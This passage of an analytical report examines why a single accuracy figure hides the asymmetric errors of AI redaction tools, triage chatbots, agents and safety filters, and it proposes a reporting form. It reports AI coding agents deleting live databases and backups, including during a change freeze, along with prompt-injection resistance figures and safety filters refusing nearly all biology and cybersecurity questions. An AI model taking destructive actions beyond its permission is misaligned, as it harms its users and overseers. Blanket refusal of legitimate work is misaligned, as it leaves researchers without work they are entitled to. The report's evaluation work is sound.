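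Redaction is harder to test this way, because a computer can check a sum but a person usually has to decide whether a passage is sensitive. A simpler version is still possible. Suppose an agency is about to release 100,000 documents, and 5,000 of them look risky because they are badly scanned or because a second tool disagrees with the first. Reviewers read 2,000 of the risky documents and find 8 misses, then read 1,000 of the other 95,000 and find none. They read 40% of the risky group, so each miss they found there represents 2.5, and they estimate 20 misses in total. A random sample of 3,000 from the whole release would more likely than not have contained none of those 20.

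If a check of 1,000 documents finds no missed leaks, the estimate is zero, but up to 285 of the 95,000 supposedly safe documents could still contain leaks. Targeted sampling finds leaks efficiently where the agency expects them, but ruling them out elsewhere still takes a large random sample.

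## Which other AI tasks have one irreversible error?

Chatbots advise people whether to go to hospital, AI agents delete files and spend money for their users, and filters decide which requests a chatbot may answer. As in redaction, one kind of error in each of these tasks is usually much harder to undo than the other.

### Medical triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Advising less urgent care than a patient needs (under-triage) can cause a fatal delay, while advising more urgent care than necessary (over-triage) mostly wastes time and money.

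OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its service for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. The researchers ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race or whether relatives had played down the symptoms. Three doctors set the correct level of urgency, and half the cases had only one right answer.

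| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

Overall accuracy on these cases, calculated from the counts, was 66%. The paper's abstract omits that figure and reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, which is more useful to a patient. In all 33 under-triaged responses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so it never told anyone with an emergency to stay at home. It over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

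Adding measurements to the cases raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because ChatGPT Health over-triaged far fewer mild cases. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 15 to 18 of 32 responses. That increase could easily be chance, but the gain in accuracy did not come from catching more emergencies.

The 52% comes from only four cases, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in none of its 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would cut the rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested.

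The format of the answer matters too. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They varied whether each case kept its original wording or read like a patient's message, and whether the model had to choose a lettered option or could answer freely.

| Wording and answer format | Accuracy, 60 cases | Under-triage, 4 emergency cases |
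|---|---|---|
| Original, lettered option | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, lettered option | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, while the highest under-triage rate was three times the lowest. However, the 50% figure probably overstates the danger. Many of those answers told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, say, a blood sugar test was high. The scale had no level for such advice, so the judges scored it as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered both safe. Reporting error rates separately can therefore still mislead if the categories are too coarse.

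*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on respiratory questions, using 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice in 88.7% of responses and Grok 4.1 in 75.3%. Most of that gap came from under-triage, the more dangerous error, which accounted for 13 of Grok's 20 additional failures. Over-triage accounted for only 3. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of responses and Grok in 22%.

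Over-triage can also do permanent harm. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* points out that over-triage diverts resources and can worsen crowding in emergency departments, which is associated with worse outcomes. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage, but it could delay treatment for the people who most needed it.

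### AI agents

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The same command deleted the backups kept alongside the database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Its founder began rebuilding the records from payments, calendars and emails before the hosting company, Railway, restored the data from separate disaster backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

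Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case, in which an agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent changes. We can't tell from these incidents how often agents destroy data, because nobody counts the tasks that agents finish safely.

Benchmarks can measure how often harmful outcomes occur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes a score for completing computer tasks and, from a separate safety test, a rate of harmful outcomes.

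| Model | Task score (OSWorld 2.0) | Harmful outcomes in the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 2.4% |

The best and worst task scores differ by seven points, but the harm rates differ by a factor of nine. The announcement discusses the task score in its section on computer use and reports the harm rates only in a table near the end. OpenAI designed the safety test itself and chose tasks likely to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't predict how often these models cause harm in ordinary use.

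OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down the harm in similar tests. It also measures the effect of a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when the model should ask the user before acting.

| Harmful outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
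| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

With the policy, Astra made fewer unauthorised transactions but leaked data about as often. The small improvement in the overall rate therefore came from errors that are easier to correct, since a bank can often refund a payment but nobody can recall leaked data. The table omits the number of trials, so a reader can't calculate how high the true rate of destructive actions might be when the measured rate is zero.

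The same kind of harm can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, compares private information in a draft, which the user can delete, with the same information in a message already sent.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark called AgentRelBench, whose 20 tasks come from customer service and IT support. An agent that does something wrong but authorised fails the task, but the benchmark records damage only if the agent makes an irreversible change outside its task. This includes actions that the agent's tools can't undo, such as deleting a case file or sending a notification, and actions taken without the required permission, such as changing a system before an approval board has agreed. The benchmark treats the second kind as irreversible because resetting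 the system doesn't supply the missing permission. This is a loose use of "irreversible", since the practical effects may disappear completely. A company would do better to report unauthorised but repairable changes separately from deletions.

As the paper's title suggests, an agent may cause damage in only some of its attempts at a task. If it does so in one attempt out of ten, a single trial has a 10% chance of revealing the damage, while ten independent trials have a 65% chance.

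### Filters for dangerous requests

When a filter lets a chatbot answer a dangerous request, the developer can't make the user forget the answer. A user whose harmless request is blocked loses time but can appeal or look elsewhere.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions did not involve a switch.

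That figure shows that the filter leaves most users alone, but it does not measure misses or false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are dangerous and the filter triggers in 40,000. Whether it caught all 100 or none of them, 96% of sessions would involve no switch.

The filters affect some users much more than others. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The test questions were presumably harmless, so the filters could constantly obstruct a biologist's work even though the average user rarely notices them.

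A false alarm does less harm when the request falls back to another model than when it is refused outright. Because a filter's threshold should reflect the harm each kind of error does, this justifies a more sensitive filter. Anthropic has accepted some of this trade-off, saying in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that keeping visible safeguards robust would "unfortunately mean more false positives" while it improved them.

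Anthropic also reports the two errors separately when it tests how its models respond to requests. On cybersecurity cases in its coding tool, it reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. For Fable 5, it reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests in several areas, but some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Publishing only the rate of refusing harmless requests would have left out that decline.

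OpenAI gives figures for a related defence, against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In its own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for the earlier model. The success rate rose by only 3.56 percentage points, but the miss rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

### How these tasks differ from redaction

A company can make some deletions reversible without improving the agent. When the PocketOS agent sent its command, Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website but carried out commands from other software immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both, according to Tom's Hardware. A backup can also restore deleted data, though a leaked name has no equivalent. Without a working backup, a deletion can be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes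 TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

One triage error usually harms one patient, while one release of records can expose thousands of people. But if a chatbot with millions of users underestimates a particular kind of asthma attack, it could give the same bad advice to many patients with those symptoms. What a filter misses can harm people who never used the chatbot, so the user's tolerance for risk is a poor guide to how strict the filter should be.

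Filters also face adversaries who look for requests that get through and can try again after each failure, so a low average miss rate is less reassuring for a filter than for a redaction tool. Most people who write government files aren't trying to fool a redaction tool, so its average miss rate on similar files is a reasonable forecast.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured this kind of risk with 1,810 attacks that used hidden instructions. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer can judge the risk from a persistent attacker better with these figures than with a success rate per attempt. But they cover only attacks that Gray Swan had already collected, and attackers may find better ones.

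### When is plain accuracy enough?

Accuracy is an adequate summary when the two kinds of error do about the same harm, people can correct both, and the two classes are about equally common. For example, an agency might use AI to route incoming requests to two offices that each handle about half of them. If a request goes to the wrong office, a clerk forwards it the same day. A tool with 97% accuracy then causes 30 short delays per thousand requests, and it makes little difference which office receives the misrouted requests.

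The most important condition is that the two kinds of error do similar harm. If they do exactly equal harm, the more accurate tool always does less harm overall, even when one class is rare. Having classes of similar size matters because officials seldom know exactly how much harm each error does. When each class makes up half the items, a tool that misses half of either class can be at most 75% accurate, whereas a tool can miss half the sensitive items and still be highly accurate if those items are rare.

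Errors also have to be correctable in practice, which means someone must notice them in time to fix them. If a misdirected request sits in the wrong office until the requester's deadline has passed, forwarding it no longer helps. An agency that handles urgent requests should report separately how often the tool misdirects them, even if its overall accuracy is 97%.

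## What should an evaluation report state before deployment?

An agency can report a single accuracy figure for a tool that forwards requests to the right office. It should report much more for a tool that redacts records, but the law rarely requires this. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US government's rules for its own agencies explicitly require separate rates for misses and over-redactions.

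### What do existing rules require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in education, policing and public services, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Developers must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that "accuracy" here means how well a system does its job. Developers choose their own metrics and must justify their choice.

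The paper gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. An app that never detected melanoma could score about the same. A regulator could object that accuracy is the wrong metric here, but the Act does not name the right one. It requires developers to document how accuracy differs between groups of people, but does not explicitly require them to report missed cancers and false alarms separately.

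Other duties in the Act are more useful for redaction. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy, so a developer would probably have to warn buyers that a tool misses more names on badly scanned pages. The European Commission's *Annex IV*, as it read in May 2026, also requires dated and signed test reports and a plan for monitoring the system in use.

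None of these duties applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to describe procedures and leave developers to decide which errors are acceptable.

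Even then, the rules will not cover a court that redacts its judgments. The European Commission's list of examples, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, puts the anonymisation of court decisions outside the high-risk category because it is an administrative task that does not affect how a judge decides a case. That is true, but a name left in a published judgment can endanger a witness however the judge ruled.

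Since 3 April 2026, US agencies have had to follow rules for "high-impact" AI set out in a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget. A use of AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's privacy or information the government has marked as classified. A FOIA redaction tool or the State Department's declassification model could therefore qualify, although, as Adam Marshall complained, the memo does not presume that FOIA work is high-impact.

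Agencies must test high-impact tools before using them, monitor them afterwards, and have someone who was not involved in development review an assessment of their effects. An official then signs to accept the risk. These minimum practices do not specify which errors to count, so the official could sign after seeing only an accuracy figure.

Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. This is unfortunate because a pilot is often the only time people review the same records as the tool and can count its misses, as in the State Department's test on the 1997 cables.

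Agencies also decide for themselves which of their uses are high-impact. The Department of Labor put only one tool in that category, a scrubber for personal information, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Environmental Protection Agency removed a records management system from the category. In its public inventory, the Department of Labor describes the scrubber as "dramatically reducing manual effort" while protecting privacy, but gives no error rate.

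One way for a hospital to share patients' records under US health privacy rules is to have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small" and document the analysis. The rules do not attach a number to "very small", but the expert must assess the risk to people, which a count of missed words can't measure.

Voluntary guidance comes closer to recommending separate error rates. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists false positive and false negative rates as examples of what to measure. STARD, a checklist for studies of medical tests, includes a table of test results against correct diagnoses and confidence intervals for the main figures, and STARD-AI adapts the checklist to AI. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers how developers ran and scored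 each test. A redaction report could follow STARD most closely, because redaction tools and medical tests both sort cases into two groups.

### A reporting form

Each of the nine items in this form would have exposed a real failure or a misleading figure.

| What to report | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| 1. The unit and the denominator | Todd Blanche's error rate of 0.001% for the Epstein files, which counted all the material instead of the victims |
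| 2. All four counts, plus the items left to people | The 346 conflicting releases behind the State Department's 98.97% |
| 3. The score for doing nothing, on the same items | The department's baseline, which included 28,433 cables that the accuracy figure left out |
| 4. Miss rates by document, person and type of identifier, with intervals | Presidio's recall of 71% on court judgments, although it missed every application number |
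| 5. The threshold and the cost ratio it implies | The State Department's thresholds, which imply that a wrong release is only ten times as bad as a wrong withholding |
| 6. How the test files differ from the live ones | Privacy Filter's recall of 98% in OpenAI's headline test and 49% to 85% on six other collections |
| 7. What is still readable in the finished file, after human review | Meta's trial slides, which still contained the text under the black boxes |
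| 8. What the agency will do after a leak | The Justice Department's expectation that Epstein's victims would find and report their own names |
| 9. Misses found after release | The survivors whom the department's website still identified six months later |

The four counts are hard to interpret unless the report also states who decided which items were sensitive. The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified records, asked whether the State Department's model was trained on first decisions or on decisions made after an appeal. It noted that agencies release more material in about a third of appeals. A model could therefore match an agency's first decisions perfectly and repeat all their mistakes. Appeals also correct only mistaken withholding, because nobody appeals to have a released document withheld.

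Breaking down misses by type of identifier matters most when an agency's files contain a lot of one type. In OpenAI's simple English examples with a clue before the sensitive item, Privacy Filter caught 86% of items overall. It caught every account number but only 71% of passwords and other credentials. The overall figure would be a poor guide for an office that wanted to share computer logs, where credentials may be common.

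The ten-to-one ratio in the table comes from the State Department's two thresholds. If the scores are calibrated, these thresholds imply that a wrong release is as bad as 100 reviews and a wrong withholding is as bad as 10. The department may never have chosen this ratio. Its slides, which the National Academies published, link the thresholds to a test error rate of 1%. If that rate combined both kinds of error, nobody had to decide how much worse one was than the other. If the form had shown the ratio, the responsible official might well have asked for a higher one for cables that could identify an informant.

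To complete item 7, a tester has to open the file the agency is about to publish. Suppose a tool catches 980 of 1,000 sensitive items and a reviewer finds half of the other 20. The software that creates the final file then masks all 990 but fails to remove the underlying text for 1% of them. About 20 items are still readable, as many as before the review. A test that stopped after the review would have measured 99% recall, but recall in the published file is 98%. Extracting all the text from the finished file and searching it for known names would catch the fault in minutes.

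For item 8, an agency should name the person who can take a file offline at night or on a weekend. It should also explain how staff will search the rest of the release for the same name and who will warn the people exposed. Correcting over-redactions requires the original. Under a proposal published by Sunshine Week, an annual campaign for open government, AI tools would redact a new copy instead of altering the stored record, and would list the legal exemption behind each redaction. The proposal also calls for human checks, but not for error rates.

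Item 9 will be empty before the first release, so the report should state who will fill it in and when. A count of the leaks that people notice is only a minimum, but two separate searches can give an estimate of the total. Suppose victims' lawyers find 40 exposed names and an auditor finds 30, with 20 names on both lists. The auditor found half of the lawyers' names, so the auditor's 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 60. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate is likely to be low, because both searches tend to find the easy cases and miss the hard ones.

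### The State Department's 98.97%, rewritten

With the form filled in from the department's own counts, its headline would become:

The State Department tested its model on 78,023 cables from 1997 that people also reviewed. The model left 28,433 cables for people to decide, marked 48,707 for release, and marked 883 for withholding. The reviewers wanted to keep secret 346 of the cables it marked for release, which were about 13% of all the cables they exempted (95% interval: 11.6% to 14.1%). They would have released 164 of the cables it marked for withholding. The model agreed with the reviewers on 98.97% of the cables it decided, but releasing all of those cables unread would have scored 97.85%. The model's thresholds imply that a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong withholding. The evaluation does not report how sensitive the 346 cables were, how many people they could have harmed,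 how many exempt cables the reviewers missed, or how many misses the extra controls caught. It also omits what the department would do after a wrong release and how many wrong releases it has found since.

The interval treats the cables as independent, so the true range is probably wider. The second paragraph lists information missing from the department's published results, though some of it may exist in internal files.

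The department could fill some of these gaps without revealing secrets. Reviewers need a legal ground to exempt a cable, so the department could publish how many of the 346 fell under each ground. Readers could then tell whether the model mostly let through old diplomatic gossip or the names of intelligence sources.

Two details limit how far the test result applies to other files. The model was trained on cables marked confidential or secret, according to Government Executive (2023), so we can infer little from it about cables with a higher marking. The model also covered only the State Department's own reasons for secrecy. By June 2024 the department was improving a separate "referrals model", according to slides by the U.S. Department of State (2024), presumably to spot cables that other agencies need to review. If another agency reads a cable before its release, it might catch sensitive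 material the model missed. The department would have to include that review in its evaluation to report a result for the whole process.

### What is the agency claiming?

The evidence an agency needs depends on whether it claims that a tool can help reviewers, replace a first review, or release records without any review.

To show that a tool helps, an agency has to test reviewers with and without it. It could randomly give half its reviewers records with the tool's suggestions and the other half the same records unmarked, then compare misses and time. If reviewers normally miss 10% of sensitive items, each group needs about 430 sensitive items to give the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. Detecting a fall to 8% would take about 3,200 per group. These figures assume that misses are independent, and a few careless reviewers could easily distort the result. The tool's own recall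 matters less here, because a tool with mediocre recall could still help by finding names that tired people overlook, and a very good one could do harm if reviewers stopped reading the unmarked text.

Some offices have two people read each record in turn. If a tool replaces the first reader, the agency needs to know how many items both the tool and the second reader will miss. In this invented example, 1,000 items are sensitive.

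| | First reader is a person | First reader is the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Items missed on the first reading | 100 | 50 |
| Share of those that the second reader catches | 90% | 60% |
| Items left readable | 10 | 20 |

The tool misses half as many items as the first reader it replaces, but twice as many items leak after the second reader's check. This could happen if the tool mostly misses unusual names that the second reader also finds hard to recognise. A comparison that left out the second reader would have favoured the tool.

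Releasing records without review requires the most evidence, because no one will catch what the tool misses. The tool has to be tested on new records like the live ones, and the upper bound on its miss rate has to be below the agency's limit. Such a test can take thousands of sensitive items. The agency also has to keep sampling what the tool releases and be ready to stop using it.

Agencies can shift, without noticing, from claiming that a model helps reviewers to claiming that it can release documents without review. In his article for the American Historical Association, Jeffery Charlston wrote that declassification would remain "machine-assisted review", with people making the final judgment. The U.S. Department of State promised in its 2024 slides that humans would always be involved, and listed their jobs as labelling training data, checking quality, reviewing cables the model was unsure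 of and noticing new topics. None of these jobs involves reading every cable the model clears. For the 1998 cables, the department accepted the model's decision on 80% and checked a sample of the releases. For most of the cables, it therefore needed evidence that would support release without review.

### Objections to reporting this much

Readers will still want a single accuracy figure. In October 2023, Federal News Network reported that the State Department's model was "97% as accurate as humans", citing Eric Stein. That figure could mean that the model agreed with reviewers 97% of the time, or that it was right almost as often as they were. Stein added that some of the remaining 3% came from problems with the data rather than from review decisions.

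An agency asked for a single number can give a more useful one than headline accuracy. "Of every 1,000 cables the model clears, about seven should have stayed secret" is as easy to quote as 98.97%, and a reader can multiply it by the size of the release. A buyer comparing ten tools could rank them by expected loss, using a stated ratio of the harm from a wrongful release to the harm from a needless redaction. The report should still include the counts behind these figures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that combining several metrics into one makes it harder for outsiders to see which errors the developer chose to prioritise. They add that reporting the metrics separately does not avoid the choice, because someone still has to set a pass mark for each.

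A detailed report could help people find leaks. The counts are fairly harmless, since knowing that a tool missed 346 documents doesn't reveal which ones. A description of what the tool misses is more useful to someone looking for leaks. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that Privacy Filter often misses phone numbers spelled out in words, so anyone with files redacted by the model could search them for such numbers. But agencies need the same information to choose a tool and check its output. They could publish the counts at once and share specific weaknesses only with buyers and auditors until they have searched their earlier releases for the resulting leaks.

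A small agency could fairly object to the cost of labelling test documents. If two people each spent 15 minutes on each of 300 documents, the work would take 150 hours, or about a month for one person, and cost $7,500 at $50 an hour. Even a perfect result would show only that fewer than about 1% of similar documents contain a miss. The State Department could easily afford this, since it spent about $400,000 to develop and train its model, according to Federal News Network. A town clerk who releases 200 documents a year would do better to read them all.

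Agencies between these extremes can share the work. The Office of Management and Budget's memo asks a council of chief AI officers to develop common templates and technical resources, which could include this kind of form and a set of invented names to plant in records. The memo also allows an agency without access to a vendor's model to send the vendor test data and get the results back. This costs little, but the vendor could tune its tool to the test data, so the agency should withhold some of it. An agency that can't afford even this can still use a tool to suggest redactions, as long as people read everything before release.

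Strict demands on AI can also keep a worse manual process in place. If an agency requires a miss rate of 0.1% from a tool but never measures its staff's miss rate, it may reject a tool that would halve the number of leaks. In the RedactionBench study, people left about one in ten mandatory items readable. The fairest remedy is to fill in the same form for the current process. The memo already requires agencies to assess the expected benefit of a high-impact tool against their existing process, though it does not mention miss rates. A tool that replaces a first review should be required to leak no more than the process it changes. If the alternative is to release everything unread, as the State Department feared, a tool that misses 13% of the secrets is a large improvement.

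A tool with a lower miss rate can still expose more people if it lets an agency release more documents. Suppose an agency reviews 10,000 documents by hand each year and releases them, and each names one person it should protect. If it misses 1% of the names, it exposes 100 people. If a tool cuts the miss rate to 0.5% but lets the agency release 100,000 such documents a year, the agency exposes 500. The public gains 90,000 documents, which may be worth the added harm, but the agency should set limits in advance on both the miss rate and the number of people exposed.
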